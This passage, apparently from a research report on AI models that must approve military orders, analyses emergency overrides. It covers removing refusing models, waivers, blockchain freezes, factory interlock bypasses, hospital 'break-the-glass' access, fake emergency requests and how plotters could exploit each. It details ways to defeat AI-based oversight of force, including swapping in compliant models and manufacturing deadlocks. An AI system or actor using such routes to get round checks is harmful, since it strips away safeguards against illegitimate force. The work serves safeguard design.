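An official who can't overrule a model may be able to replace it. This requires only control over which models vote, not an emergency procedure, and it can look like routine maintenance. The effect lasts much longer than that of overriding one order, because the new model votes on every order that follows.

Whether an official can force an order through by removing the models that refuse it depends on how the rule is worded. Suppose three of five models approve an order and two refuse. If the rule requires four approvals, removing the two that refused doesn't help, because only three remain. If it requires approval from every installed model, removing them makes the approval unanimous. Replacing the refusing models with compliant ones works under either wording. An official who may keep swapping models doesn't need to corrupt one. If each candidate independently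 has a 10% chance of approving a given illegitimate order, the official will need to try ten candidates on average to find one that approves it.

Armed forces already screen people in a similar way. According to Wiese, the Air Force's reliability programme removes missile officers who might launch without an order and those who seem less likely to turn their keys when ordered. That makes sense for officers whose job is to carry out an authentic order, but screening out AI models that seem less likely to comply would remove the refusals that a rule requiring agreement is meant to produce.

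The nearest real case is the 2026 dispute between Anthropic and the US defence department, although Anthropic's Claude models had no vote on orders. Anthropic's terms barred using Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". In January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the department to put "any lawful use" wording into its AI contracts. *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), Bot Mutiny's blog summary of the later court opinion, describes what happened next. On 24 February Hegseth gave the company three days to accept the new terms, and it refused on the 26th. On 3 March he formally declared Claude a supply chain risk. On 6 March the department ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

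Kane and Chaudhry (2026) report in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* that US Central Command used Claude to generate and rank roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of Operation Epic Fury, the campaign against Iran. On 1 May the Pentagon increased the number of frontier AI suppliers cleared for its most highly classified networks from one to eight, which should make it easier to remove the next supplier that objects.

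In June the government made this response general policy. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) directs agencies to end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policy, including its guarantees against interference by suppliers. The Council on Foreign Relations notes that observers largely see the contract rule as a response to the Anthropic dispute.

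The courts have split. In the summer, a federal judge in California found that the Pentagon had illegally punished Anthropic for criticising its views on AI use. On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon in a separate case under a different law. *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026) quotes the majority's view that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design". On 13 October, Anthropic asked the court to reconsider, arguing that the ruling exposes companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The request was still pending on 20 November, when *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicted that the full court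 would probably hear the case.

The department's worry is serious, because a supplier that can secretly change a military model has a veto that no voter gave it. But if the department could remove models from a concurrence requirement on the same grounds, it would be choosing its own overseers. A six-month removal process is far too slow to help defend a power station, but it may suit someone plotting to seize power. The public learned about this removal partly because Anthropic had the money and the motive to sue. If a government quietly retrained a model it owned, there might be no one to object.

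### A waiver by senior officials

A waiver suspends the rule itself. Directive 3000.09 has a clear example, because its senior review requires unanimous agreement among people. The vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the under secretaries for policy and for research must all approve a new autonomous weapon before it enters formal development. The vice chairman and the under secretaries for policy and for acquisition must then all approve the weapon before the military fields it.

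In cases of "urgent military need", any one of those four officials may ask the deputy secretary of defense to waive these requirements, so one request and one signature can replace two rounds of unanimous approval. The clause doesn't define urgent military need, has no expiry, and doesn't require anyone to publish the waiver. Some duties stay in place, including weapons testing and a separate legal review. But the senior officials check that work before they approve a weapon, so a waiver removes the people who would have noticed if it was poor.

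It isn't clear whether anyone has used the waiver clause. Breaking Defense (2023) quotes a Pentagon spokesperson who said in 2019 that the department had not required any weapon to go through the senior review. The outlet points out that either no weapon had met the criteria or the department had waived the review for those that did. Human Rights Watch (2023) counts the waiver among the loopholes that the 2023 directive kept from the 2012 version.

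The clause may be changed or removed. NSPM-11, signed on 5 June 2026, gave the department 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive. As of early December there was no public report of a new version, so the 2023 text was the latest available.

NSPM-11 contains a much tighter waiver than the clause for autonomous weapons, which has no time limit or reporting duty. An agency head can keep using a software supplier that the memorandum would otherwise exclude, but only for up to a year, and must report the exception in writing to two presidential advisers within 30 days. These reports stay inside the executive branch, so they wouldn't help much if the president were the one attempting to seize power.

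A concurrence requirement would be especially vulnerable to waiver if it existed only as department policy. Kane and Chaudhry describe a Barrier Removal Board, created in January 2026, that can waive testing, contracting and hiring requirements unless a statute imposes them. A board like this could not waive a concurrence requirement that was set by statute. The comparison with Directive 3000.09 also understates the risk in one way. The directive covers decisions to develop and field weapons, which take months or years, whereas a concurrence requirement covers each order to use them. A single waiver would therefore exempt every order the government gave until the waiver ended.

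### Comparing the six forms

No one has tested these forms side by side for decisions to use armed force, so the ratings below are judgements about a gate like the one at the power station. Reversibility refers to the rule, since nobody can undo a drone attack.

| Form | Speed | People needed | Visibility | Reversibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower threshold | Seconds if automatic, minutes if an official decides | None or one | High if the gate reports each change to an outside body | Easy: restore the old number |
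| Single human key | Minutes | One | High if the gate reports each use | Easy: cancel the credential |
| Timeout | As long as the clock runs | None | Low, because nobody signs | Easy in design, but it repeats while links stay down |
| Advance authority | Minutes, even with the capital cut off | One officer, plus the leader who signed earlier | Low if the instructions are secret | Hard while communications are down |
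| Replacement of a model | Days to months | A few officials and technicians | Low, unless the supplier objects publicly | Hard: the new model affects every later vote |
| Waiver | Hours to days | Two under Directive 3000.09 | Low, unless the law requires publication | Depends on whether the waiver expires |

The timeout and the automatic threshold need no human decision, so a plotter gains the most from attacking them by purely technical means. Replacing a model is the slowest form of override but the hardest to notice and undo. A single key is dangerous if the wrong person holds it, but using it leaves a name in the record.

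### What blockchains add on speed and breadth

Some measurements of emergency overrides come from blockchains. A blockchain is a shared ledger that many separately run computers keep in agreement, and the programs that run on it, called protocols, hold and lend large sums. Although in principle nobody can stop a valid transaction, many systems have emergency powers to do so because thieves keep finding flaws in the code. Elem and Talmon (2026), in *Legitimate Overrides in Decentralized Protocols*, classify these powers, model their costs and compare how they performed.

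Their grid classifies overrides by scope and authority. Scope is how much an override affects, and it has five levels: the whole network, one asset such as a digital currency, one protocol, one feature of a protocol (a module), or particular accounts. Authority is who can trigger it: a fixed group of keyholders, a delegated committee with a limited mandate, or the wider community by vote. This gives 15 combinations. For example, when the operators of BNB Chain stopped the entire network during a $570 million theft in 2022, they used keyholder authority at the broadest scope. A community vote to recover stolen money from two accounts would use the widest authority at the narrowest scope.

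Overrides for armed force can vary in the same two ways, by scope and by who holds them. A minister's key might release one order, all orders in one city, or every order in the country. A committee or a parliament could hold the key instead.

The cost model adds up what an override design m can be expected to cost:

ExpectedCost(m) = CentralizationCost(m) + Σ Pr[h] · (Time(m) · DamageRate(h) + BlastRate(m))

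The sum runs over the possible types of incident, h. Pr[h] is the probability of each type, and DamageRate(h) is how fast it causes losses. Time(m) is how long the design takes to contain the incident, and BlastRate(m) is the one-off disruption to people uninvolved in it. CentralizationCost(m) is the loss of trust from having the override, even if nobody ever uses it.

Suppose there is a 10% chance of a theft that drains $1 million a minute. The expected loss is $3 million if keyholders stop it in 30 minutes and $7.5 million if a committee takes 75 minutes. If both options are equally disruptive, the keyholders are the better choice only if the extra distrust they cause costs less than $4.5 million. A three-day vote would give an expected loss of $432 million, although in a real theft the funds would usually run out long before then.

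Elem and Talmon allow h to include "no incident", but their formula would then count disruption even when nothing had happened, so the sum should cover only real incidents. They also treat disruption as independent of how long the override lasts, which is doubtful for a market and plainly wrong for troops who are allowed to use force for a month instead of an hour. The centralisation cost is the hardest part to apply to a state. For a blockchain, it is a fraction of the system's market value, adjusted for public opinion. A state would have to estimate the chance that someone uses the override to seize power, and the model does not include an opponent who chooses an attack because the override exists.

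The dataset covers 705 incidents from 2016 to 2026. An override could in theory have helped in 601 of them, which together involved $9.6 billion in losses. The rest were mostly frauds or economic collapses that no pause could have prevented. People used emergency powers in 130 cases, and the comparisons of speed and success use the 52 best-documented ones.

Keyholders took a median of about 30 minutes to contain an incident, committees took about 60 to 90 minutes, and community votes took days or weeks. The paper gives no confidence intervals or significance tests for these differences, and the groups are very uneven, with 38 keyholder cases, nine committee cases and five votes. The gap between votes and the rest is still believable because holding a vote takes time, but the difference between keyholders and committees is much less certain.

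Faster action didn't clearly bring better results. Average containment success was 38.0% for keyholders, 54.4% for committees and 87.8% for votes. The figure for votes is a misleading measure of emergency response because several votes recovered money that somebody else had already frozen. Keyholders may also have faced the fastest attacks. Nine cases are too few to establish Elem and Talmon's claim that committees are a "sweet spot".

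Overrides confined to an account or module had a mean success rate of 43.5%, against 40.4% for those that covered a whole protocol or network. The median success rates were 25.8% and 10.0%. The narrow overrides were also somewhat faster, with a median time of 90 minutes against 114. There is no significance test, and the means are close enough that chance could easily explain the gap. The results are therefore only weak evidence that designers can keep an override's scope small without making it noticeably less effective.

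A narrow override can still fail to stop the action it targets. In November 2025 the operators of the Sonic blockchain froze a thief's accounts within two hours, but 78.5% of the money was still lost. The freeze blocked only direct transfers, and the thief had signed permissions that let another account move the funds.

The paper's only reported p-value, below 0.001, comes from a test of whether losses follow a power law, a pattern in which a few huge events dominate. Elem and Talmon take it as confirmation, but in the standard version of that test, a small p-value is evidence against a power law. The losses are still clearly concentrated, since fewer than 50 incidents caused about 80% of them. Elem and Talmon have even less evidence for their claim that public support lowers the cost of having an override. They used a program to score the tone of 271 online posts, which was almost neutral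 on average, and they assumed the link between tone and cost in their formula.

Most of these overrides stop transactions, so they are more like an off-switch for weapons than a minister's power to release them. A few moved money without the holder's signature, which is closer to releasing weapons. In the clearest cases, groups made the decision. On the Sui network, the operators froze $162 million in stolen funds, and holders of 90.9% of the voting stake then approved the recovery. At StakeWise, an emergency group of seven parties, in which the core team had only one signature, took back $20.7 million from a thief. The core team then began a vote to give up the emergency power it had used.

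## How emergency bypasses become routine in factories and hospitals

Blockchain operators use their emergency powers only occasionally, but factory and hospital staff run into safeguards during ordinary work, and some override one every day. Factories and hospitals therefore provide better evidence of what happens to an override after months or years of use.

### The air hose at Illiopolis

The Formosa Plastics plant in Illiopolis, Illinois, made the plastic PVC by heating vinyl chloride under pressure in large reactors. Vinyl chloride is highly flammable, and opening the valve at the bottom of a reactor during a batch would release it into the building. An interlock prevented this by disabling the valve's switch whenever the reactor's pressure was above 10 pounds per square inch.

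According to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Vinyl Chloride Monomer Explosion* (2007), the plant's previous owner, Borden Chemical, had planned for a reactor overheating. Operators would first cool the reactor, add a chemical to stop the reaction and vent some of the pressure. If that failed, they would open the bottom valve and connect the reactor to an empty one to give the contents more room. The aim was to keep a relief device from releasing vinyl chloride into the outside air, which Borden would have had to report to regulators.

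But an overheating reactor would be well above 10 psi, so the interlock would hold the valve shut just when the operators needed it open. Borden therefore fitted the valve's air lines with quick-release connectors. An operator could unplug the valve from its control system, plug in an emergency air hose and force the valve open.

The plant's rules required a supervisor to authorise the use of the hose, but not to watch it being used. The supervisor might be busy elsewhere and unable to come quickly. In 1992 Borden's hazard review recommended that supervisors witness every interlock bypass, and that the company replace the hose with a system that needed a supervisor's key. Borden did neither. The team that updated the review in 1999 recognised that draining a running reactor by mistake could cause a fire and injuries, and knew that something similar had already happened. It still accepted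 the interlock, written procedures and training as adequate protection.

Formosa bought the plant in 2002 and cut staff the day it took over. Under Borden, each area had a group leader who knew when the hose was appropriate and could usually get the shift supervisor's permission. Formosa eliminated the group leaders without analysing how this would affect safety, leaving one shift supervisor responsible for the whole plant. Permission became harder to get, but anyone could still reach the hose, and nobody could tell when a worker had used it.

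In February 2004, about 60 days before the explosion, an operator used the hose without permission and emptied a running reactor into a tank meant for finished batches. The pressure rose too high, and the tank vented vinyl chloride outdoors. Formosa retrained its operators, and its investigators recommended redesigning the bypass by 1 April. Staff met several times but couldn't agree on a new design and were still discussing it after the deadline.

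On the night of 23 April, an operator was cleaning reactor D306 and needed to drain the wash water from the floor below. The board concluded that he probably went by mistake to D310, which stood in the same position in another group of four reactors. D310 was in the middle of a batch at about 70 psi, and the interlock correctly kept its valve shut. The operator seems to have believed the reactor held only water and to have taken the closed valve for a fault. He couldn't check the reactor's status from the lower floor, and operators there didn't normally carry radios, so he would have had to climb the stairs to ask. He used the hose, and about 15,000 pounds of vinyl chloride escaped.

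The operator hadn't told anyone about the hose, so the workers who responded probably thought the equipment had failed. They stayed to vent the reactor until the gas exploded, at most about five minutes after the leak began. Four workers died in the explosions and a fifth died in hospital two weeks later. The operator was among the dead, so the board had to infer his thinking from the positions of the valves and hoses and from survivors' accounts.

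The same mistake could happen with any override. A person who overrides a correct refusal usually believes it is a false block, and experience will often support that belief. Suppose one order in 1,000 is illegitimate and a unanimity rule blocks 14% of the legitimate ones, as in the earlier example with five models. A minister who assumed every refusal was an error would be right about 140 times for each time they were wrong.

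### Two keys in one operator's hands

A similar accident had already happened at Formosa's plant in Baton Rouge, Louisiana, in June 2003. An operator who was cleaning one reactor went to the one beside it, unbolted a cover and opened the drain valve. About 8,000 pounds of vinyl chloride escaped but dispersed without igniting, and a supervisor closed the valve from the control room. The plant then locked its drain valves and gave the keys only to supervisors.

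Managers at Illiopolis heard about the accident but took no action. They thought the Baton Rouge plant was too different from theirs because only their own reactors had an interlock on the bottom valve, but any operator could defeat that interlock with a hose.

Formosa's plant in Delaware City used something close to a two-of-two rule, so that no operator could open a reactor's bottom valve alone. Each valve had two locks. The operator cleaning the reactor held one key and the control room operator held the other. In May 2005, more than a year after the Illiopolis explosion, the control room operator gave the second key to the cleaning operator. The cleaning operator went to the wrong reactor, undid both locks and released about 2,500 pounds of vinyl chloride.

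The control room operator was following plant policy, which the U.S. Chemical Safety Board notes was to hand over the key in the control room so that someone would always be on duty there. But this left only one person at the valve. The control room operator had agreed to let a colleague drain a reactor but couldn't see which one.

The widely spaced key switches in a Minuteman launch centre prevent this. In the power-station design, each model signs a particular order, so nobody can attach its approval to a different order. But a busy minister may lend the override credential to an aide, as the control room operator lent the key. The gate would then record the aide's decision as the minister's.

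### Why workers defeat safeguards

Operators at a Bayer CropScience plant in Institute, West Virginia, had become used to overriding an interlock meant to keep pesticide out of a treatment vessel until the liquid inside was hot enough to break it down safely. They did this because the vessel's heater was too weak to reach that temperature easily. In August 2008, they overrode the interlock while restarting the pesticide unit after a long shutdown, under pressure to resume production. Too much pesticide built up, a runaway reaction burst the vessel, and two workers died. Federal investigators found that the company had begun the restart before staff finished checking the equipment.

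Surveys in Germany suggest that bypassing machine safeguards is common. For *Bypassing of protective devices on machinery* (2006), Apfeld, Huelke and colleagues collected assessments from about 1,000 workplace safety experts and more detailed information on about 200 machines. The study found that people had bypassed over a third of the safeguards on metalworking machines, according to *Current figures on the defeating of safeguards*, a later survey by DGUV, the umbrella body for Germany's public accident insurers.

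DGUV surveyed 839 people, mostly safety professionals, between 2020 and 2022. On average, they estimated that workers had bypassed safeguards on 27.2% of machines. They estimated that workers did this temporarily, for certain tasks only, on 17.2% of machines and permanently on 10%.

Both headline figures are based on respondents' estimates rather than inspections of a representative sample of machines. DGUV recruited respondents through trade fairs, seminars, journals and social media, and their estimates varied widely. The surveys also measured different things, because the earlier figure is a share of safeguards in metalworking and the later one is a share of machines across many industries. For wood and metal firms, the closest match to the earlier survey, the later estimate was 39.6% of machines. Most respondents (57.3%) believed the practice had become less common over the previous ten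 years, but the two surveys can't confirm that.

The reasons for defeating safeguards are clearer than the rate. Respondents most often named finding and clearing faults (63.3%), setting up machines (52.1%) and repairing them (51.1%). These tasks usually require workers to watch moving parts closely or control them precisely, but a guard may hide the parts or stop the machine. If the manufacturer hasn't provided a safe way to do the job, defeating the safeguard may be the only way to finish it.

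Workers are also much more tolerant of safeguards that don't get in their way. Of DGUV's respondents, 45.4% said workers frequently or permanently defeat movable guards, such as a door that stops the machine when it opens. Only 14.9% said the same of devices such as light barriers, which stop a machine when somebody reaches into a beam and are generally less of a nuisance. Inconvenience explains this difference better than a general disregard for safety, which would affect both types. This suggests that false blocks and slow answers would do more to weaken a concurrence requirement than dislike of the rule itself.

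A temporary bypass can become permanent if nobody removes it. At Illiopolis, workers used wooden blocks to keep the water-spray system from activating during maintenance, and no procedure ensured that they removed the blocks afterwards. A switch could also turn off the gas detectors, and only its position showed that they were off. DGUV considers permanently defeated safeguards especially dangerous because people may use the machine without knowing its protection is gone. An override of the models that stayed in force after an attack would create a similar danger, because officers who arrived later might assume the models were still checking orders.

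### Managers who know

Supervisors often know about these bypasses. About half of DGUV's respondents (50.7%) said that a superior at a company where they worked or advised had known of a defeated safeguard, while 16.9% gave a clear no. Just over a fifth had seen a machine's manufacturer defeat a safeguard during installation or servicing. A few manufacturers had supplied parts that make a guard's switch register the guard as closed when it is open.

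Respondents estimated that workers had defeated safeguards on 33% of machines in companies where managers tolerated the practice, compared with 22.9% where managers did not. They put the share of machines with permanently defeated safeguards at 10.9% and 5.7%, respectively. Accidents caused by a defeated safeguard were about twice as common in companies where managers tolerated the practice (36.8% versus 17.9%).

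DGUV concludes that managers have a huge influence. They probably have some, but the survey can't show how much. The same people estimated the number of defeated safeguards and described their managers' attitudes, so someone with a low opinion of a company might have rated it badly on both. Managers may also tolerate bypasses because the machines are hard to use without them. Finally, managers can learn of a defeated safeguard through an accident, which could explain part of the difference in accidents.

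Managers also want the work finished, and DGUV notes that they often put production before safety when the two conflict. Armed forces would face a fairly similar problem. If the defence ministry reviewed its own overrides, the reviewers would belong to the organisation that wanted the orders carried out, so they would have little reason to object to an override that had ended an attack quickly, even if the emergency was doubtful.

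### Emergency access to hospital records

Hospitals build overrides into their record systems. The software limits whose records each employee can open, but a doctor who can't see a patient's allergies in an emergency might give the wrong drug. Røstad's doctoral thesis, *Access Control in Healthcare Information Systems* (2009), argues that access to information matters more than privacy in a crisis, so staff must be able to get past the controls. Computer scientists call this "breaking the glass", like the glass on a fire alarm. In *Regulating Exceptions in Healthcare using Policy Spaces*, Ardagna, De Capitani di Vimercati and colleagues warn that the practice invites abuse if it becomes routine.

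In *A Study of Access Control Requirements for Healthcare Systems*, Røstad and Edsberg (2006) examined the access logs of a hospital record system in part of Norway and found that staff used exceptions to the access rules so often and so widely that they had become the norm.

Staff at eight hospitals in central Norway could override the access rules for patient records in two ways. A general exception covered any legitimate need that the rules had failed to anticipate, and staff had to give a reason for using it, usually from a list. A separate emergency access covered urgent cases. *Tilgangsstyring av elektronisk pasientjournal* (Hystad, 2014), a master's thesis on access to patient records, cites figures from Røstad's thesis for one month of use. Staff used the general exception 54,096 times, which was 17% of the times they opened a record, and the emergency access only 67 times.

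*Artificial Intelligence–Based Framework for Analyzing Health Care Staff Security Practice* (Yeng, Nweke and colleagues, 2021) gives rougher figures that seem to describe the same data. Staff had authorised their own access to about half of some 100,000 patient records, and about 45% of users had done this, so the habit was widespread. Hystad puts emergency access at 0.07% of all record openings, but Hystad's own totals give about 0.02%. The higher figure may have been calculated from the 100,000 records instead, since 67 is 0.07% of 100,000.

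Staff came to use the exception routinely mainly because the access rules didn't fit their work. Access depended largely on an employee's role and department, while patients moved between departments and their diagnoses changed. Hystad describes a project at Rikshospitalet, a large hospital in Oslo, where exceptions accounted for about 15% of the documents that staff opened. A third of the most frequent users didn't consciously choose a reason from the list when they used the exception. In interviews with 17 frequent users, about half found it irritating and the other half said you get used to it.

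### A later test in southern Norway

By 2012, Norwegian hospitals were introducing access rules that matched employees' work more closely. *Fact sheet 14*, a Norwegian guidance note, describes "decision-based" access, in which an employee can open a patient's record only if somebody has decided to give that patient care. Sørlandet Hospital, in southern Norway, adopted this system in October 2012, and Hystad obtained its logs for August and September 2013.

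Staff used exceptions 33,577 times in those two months, about 550 times a day. Only 180 were emergency accesses. This repeats the main pattern from central Norway in a different hospital with different software. Hystad doesn't give the total number of times staff opened records, so it's unclear whether exceptions had become a smaller share of that total.

Most of the exceptions had little to do with urgent care. The most common reason was internal control or quality assurance, with 10,031 uses. Document requests from insurers, lawyers and public bodies accounted for another 4,375. The 588 secretaries averaged about 20 exceptions each, or roughly 11,700 in all, about a third of the total. Senior doctors averaged fewer than eight.

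The hospital had also loosened the main rule. Staff complained that the exceptions were cumbersome, and the software couldn't match everyone's work, so the hospital gave some employees broader access than it had wanted. This reduced the need for exceptions but also weakened the protection. A state could similarly weaken a concurrence requirement by lowering the number of required approvals every time commanders complained about false blocks.

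The emergency access remained rare in both places, which is evidence against the idea that every override becomes routine. It took more effort to use, since staff typically had to write an explanation and re-enter their password. Norwegian guidance told hospitals to follow up each use as a deviation from normal practice. But staff had an easier exception for everything else, and if the hospitals had removed it, many of those 54,096 requests might have gone through the emergency access instead. Illiopolis had only one override, and workers used it both times for jobs that weren't emergencies.

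A state could copy the Norwegian arrangement by creating an easier procedure for routine cases in which the models wrongly block an order, so that the emergency override stayed unusual. For armed force, the easier procedure would be more dangerous than the override. It might be safe if it only let commanders correct the evidence and resubmit the order to the models. But if it let them carry out blocked orders, they would have little reason to use the emergency override.

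### Logs too large to audit

Hospitals rely on checking the logs afterwards to catch misuse. Røstad and Edsberg found this infeasible, partly because the log was so large and partly because the recorded reasons were standard phrases or uninformative. Spending five minutes on each exception at Sørlandet would have required about nine full-time employees, and a reviewer who read "quality assurance" would have learned almost nothing about why someone had opened the record.

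The staff Hystad surveyed ranked the lack of suitable reasons on the list among their biggest problems. Some honest users must therefore have recorded a false reason just to get on with their work. Their log entries would look the same as those of a dishonest user who picked the same reason.

Software can reduce the number of entries that people have to check. In a pilot in Oslo, a program compared about 7.3 million record openings with patterns that might indicate misuse. It gave 150 of them an especially high score, and managers followed up 29. *Explanation-Based Auditing* (Fabbri and LeFevre, 2011) proposed searching a hospital's data for an ordinary explanation of each access, such as an appointment with the patient, and checking only the accesses that had none. The University of Michigan's hospitals had logged over four million accesses in one week.

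*Adoption and Effectiveness of AI-Based Anomaly Detection for Cross Provider Health Data* (2026) reports that such explanations could account for over 94% of accesses. If that rate held for the whole Michigan log, it could still leave up to 240,000 unexplained accesses a week. The paper also finds that early research on misuse lacked validated measures and relied on logs with too little context. AI can now read every entry, so the size of a log matters much less than it did in 2006. But if people don't record their real reasons, AI has to guess them from other data, as human auditors would.

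A log of overrides on armed force would also have less of a problem with size. If commanders issued 100 orders a day and a unanimity rule wrongly blocked 14 of them, a legislative committee with a small staff could read every override. Vague reasons would be a greater problem. The committee would learn as little from "urgent military need", the undefined phrase in the Pentagon's waiver for autonomous weapons, as the hospital learned from "quality assurance". The evidence that could explain an override might also be secret.

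### Careless users and hostile ones

The operator at Illiopolis thought he was draining water, and the secretaries at Sørlandet were mostly handling paperwork. These cases show how people stop treating an override as exceptional. The rate of routine use cannot predict whether a plotter will use the override, which might happen only once.

Two differences suggest that emergency overrides for the use of armed force would become routine more slowly than those in factories and hospitals. Far fewer people would hold a minister's credential than could reach the air hose or click through an exception. Hospitals also let staff in when there is doubt, because a delay could kill a patient and a wrongly opened record usually does less harm. Under a concurrence requirement, there is better reason to refuse an attack in doubtful cases, since nobody can undo it.

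However, many factory workers disable machine guards even though they risk injuring their own hands. A minister who overrides the models is probably far from the people the drones will attack, so fear of injury would restrain the minister even less. The temptation to override would also be greatest in a crisis, when the models are likely to block more actions wrongly.

Some hospital staff have abused their access. Hystad cites a survey of 395 Norwegian doctors, medical secretaries and radiographers in which 17.6% admitted reading a patient's record at least once without a professional reason. In a separate survey of 264 staff at Oslo University Hospital, 13.6% admitted doing so. *Effectiveness of Email Warning on Reducing Hospital Employees' Unauthorized Access* reports that a monitoring system at a large American medical centre flagged 444 employees for unauthorised access in the first seven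 months of 2018. None of these figures separates people who used an override from people whose normal access was too broad. Most of the snooping was probably out of curiosity, which is very different from planning a coup, but it happened even though the systems recorded who had opened each record.

Decay could still help a plotter who did not cause it. If a minister had overruled the models forty times for good reasons, officers would be used to accepting the minister's signature, and the supervising committee would have read the same short justification forty times. Both would be less likely to question an unlawful order with the same signature and justification.

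## Whether the override becomes the easiest route to seizure

From the first day, an override gives a plotter a second way to get force released, so the plotter doesn't have to wait for a safeguard to decay.

### Adding up the two routes

Let p be the probability that an illegitimate order gets past the models, and r the probability that it gets through the override. The plotter fails only if both attempts fail. If the two attempts are independent, the chance of success is

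1 − (1 − p)(1 − r)

This equals r + p(1 − r), so the plotter's chance is never below r, even if better models push p towards zero.

In the earlier example, five independent models must all approve, and each wrongly approves 10% of illegitimate orders, so p is 0.001%. If r is 2%, the plotter's total chance is 2.001%. Adding two more models cuts p to 0.00001%, but the total only falls to 2.00001%. Halving r would cut the total to about 1%.

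At the earlier 3% rate of wrong refusals, the two extra models would also raise the share of legitimate orders blocked from 14% to 19%, so officials would need the override more often.

Plotter's chance of success (illustrative figures, independent models)

| Rule | Models alone | With a 2% override | Legitimate orders blocked per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7-of-7 | 0.00001% | 2.00001% | 192 |
| 5-of-5 | 0.001% | 2.001% | 141 |
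| 4-of-5 | 0.046% | 2.05% | 8.5 |
| 3-of-5 | 0.86% | 2.84% | 0.26 |

Without an override, requiring four of the five models to agree instead of all five makes the plotter 46 times more likely to succeed. With a 2% override, the same change barely affects the plotter's chances and prevents most false blocks. A unanimity rule with an easy override is therefore a bad combination, because it causes many false blocks and adds little protection.

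Nobody has measured r for an armed force, and it depends heavily on who is plotting. A plotter outside the government has to deceive or threaten the minister, or steal the credential. If the minister is the plotter, r is close to 100% unless somebody else can stop the order.

The override becomes easier for a plotter to use with each additional person who can invoke it alone, even though adding models makes the unanimity rule harder to get past. If ten officers can each trigger the override, and a plotter has an independent 2% chance of getting each one to do so, the chance that at least one does is 18%.

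### When the models are the easier route

The override is the easier route only if r is greater than p, and p may be much higher than the table suggests. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* (Sahoo and Shenk, 2026) cites a 1986 experiment in which independently written versions of a program failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. It also cites evidence that AI models with a shared lineage make the same errors.

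If a third of the models' wrong approvals came from a fault common to all five, p would rise from 0.001% to about 3.3%, even under unanimity. The plotter would then be more likely to succeed through the models than through the override, which has a 2% chance of working, and the total chance of success would be about 5.3%. A state that concentrated on guarding the minister's credential would be protecting the route that is harder to exploit.

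The two routes may not be independent either. A forged intelligence report could fool both the models and the minister, so the plotter would often succeed on both routes or fail on both. This overlap reduces the total chance of success, but never below the larger of p and r.

### Hiding among legitimate overrides

A correct refusal and a false block look alike in the override log, so an investigator has to use the evidence behind the order to tell them apart. This gets harder as legitimate overrides become more common.

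At 100 legitimate orders a day, a minister who overrode every false block under the five-of-five rule would use the override about 5,150 times a year. If investigators wrongly suspected 5% of these overrides, they would open about 260 pointless inquiries a year, or five a week, while an attempted seizure might produce only one genuine case. Under a four-of-five rule, there would be about 310 legitimate overrides and 16 pointless inquiries a year, and under three-of-five, about nine overrides a year and a pointless inquiry roughly every two years.

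The inquiries would also take time, and a plotter may need only a few hours. An investigator who has opened 200 cases and found nothing will probably not treat the next one as urgent. Making false blocks rarer therefore also helps protect against misuse of the override, because people would use it less often and each use would attract more attention.

### Manufactured emergencies

An override usually has a trigger, such as a deadlock or an attack, and a plotter may be able to cause that trigger. Under a four-of-five rule, a plotter could create a deadlock by cutting the links to two models, or by feeding the models conflicting reports until they refused a lawful order. The deadlock would be real and the commander who then asked for an override would be honest, but the plotter would have chosen the timing.

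An average value of r can therefore be misleading. Suppose an illegitimate order has a 0.2% chance of getting through the override in quiet times and a 10% chance in an emergency, when the minister is rushed and the reports are confused. If emergencies take up 5% of the year, the average is about 0.7%, but a plotter who can start an emergency or wait for one has a 10% chance.

*Addressing Security and Privacy Challenges in Internet of Things* (2018) describes the same weakness in automated buildings. A system that detects a fire may unlock the doors so that residents can get out and firefighters can get in, so an intruder who can fake a fire can also get in. The work also describes a slower attack, in which repeated false alarms convince the building's administrator that the system is faulty and lead them to turn off the emergency responses. A plotter could similarly cause false blocks for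 weeks until the government suspended the concurrence requirement itself.

Sahoo and Shenk point out that one emergency setting often changes many policies at once, which makes it a valuable target. If declaring an emergency lowered the threshold, extended credentials and shortened the delay period, the plotter could get all three changes by winning one argument, that there was an emergency. The plotter can also exploit a real emergency, as Hitler's government did when it used the Reichstag fire of 1933 to suspend civil liberties.

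### False emergencies sent to technology companies

Criminals already fake emergencies to get customer data from technology companies. Police often need a warrant or subpoena before a company will hand over a user's records. When somebody is in imminent danger, police can send an emergency data request, which the company can answer at once without either document. Biometric Update's *FBI issues warning about fake Emergency Data Requests used to acquire PII* explains that these requests typically rely on an implied trust that only authorised police staff can send them.

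In March 2022 the security news site Krebs on Security reported that criminals were breaking into police email accounts and using them to send emergency data requests. By 2024 there was a market for the method. The FBI's industry notice *Easy Access to Information for Conducting Fraudulent Emergency Data Requests* (2024) describes one criminal who claimed to control government email accounts from more than 25 countries and another who taught the technique for $100. Some of the fake requests warned that a person would suffer greatly or die unless the company replied immediately. According to the FBI, criminals use this urgency so that the company spends less time analyzing the request.

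This is a true emergency path. Its main flaw is that the person asking for the exception also declares the emergency. The company can't see the supposed victim, and somebody may die if it refuses a genuine request. The sender's proof of authority may be little more than an email address, which very many officials have. If a criminal had a one-in-1,000 chance of getting into each of 1,000 accounts, the chance of getting into at least one would be 63%.

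Some companies catch fake requests. PayPal turned down one that cited a child-trafficking investigation and included a case number and a legal code. The FBI advises companies that doubt a request to contact both the sender and the authority that supposedly issued it. Contacting the authority is more useful, because a reply to a hacked account would go to the criminal.

The notice doesn't estimate how often fraudulent requests succeed, so we can't use it to estimate r. A minister's credential should also be much better protected than a police email account. The two cases are more alike in how urgency affects the reviewer. A reviewer who believes lives depend on a quick answer checks less, and that would be at least as true of a minister during an attack.

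### Beanstalk's emergency vote

Approval systems enforced by computers are more like the release gate. Beanstalk, a blockchain system that issued a currency meant to be worth one dollar, lost its funds in April 2022 through its emergency procedure.

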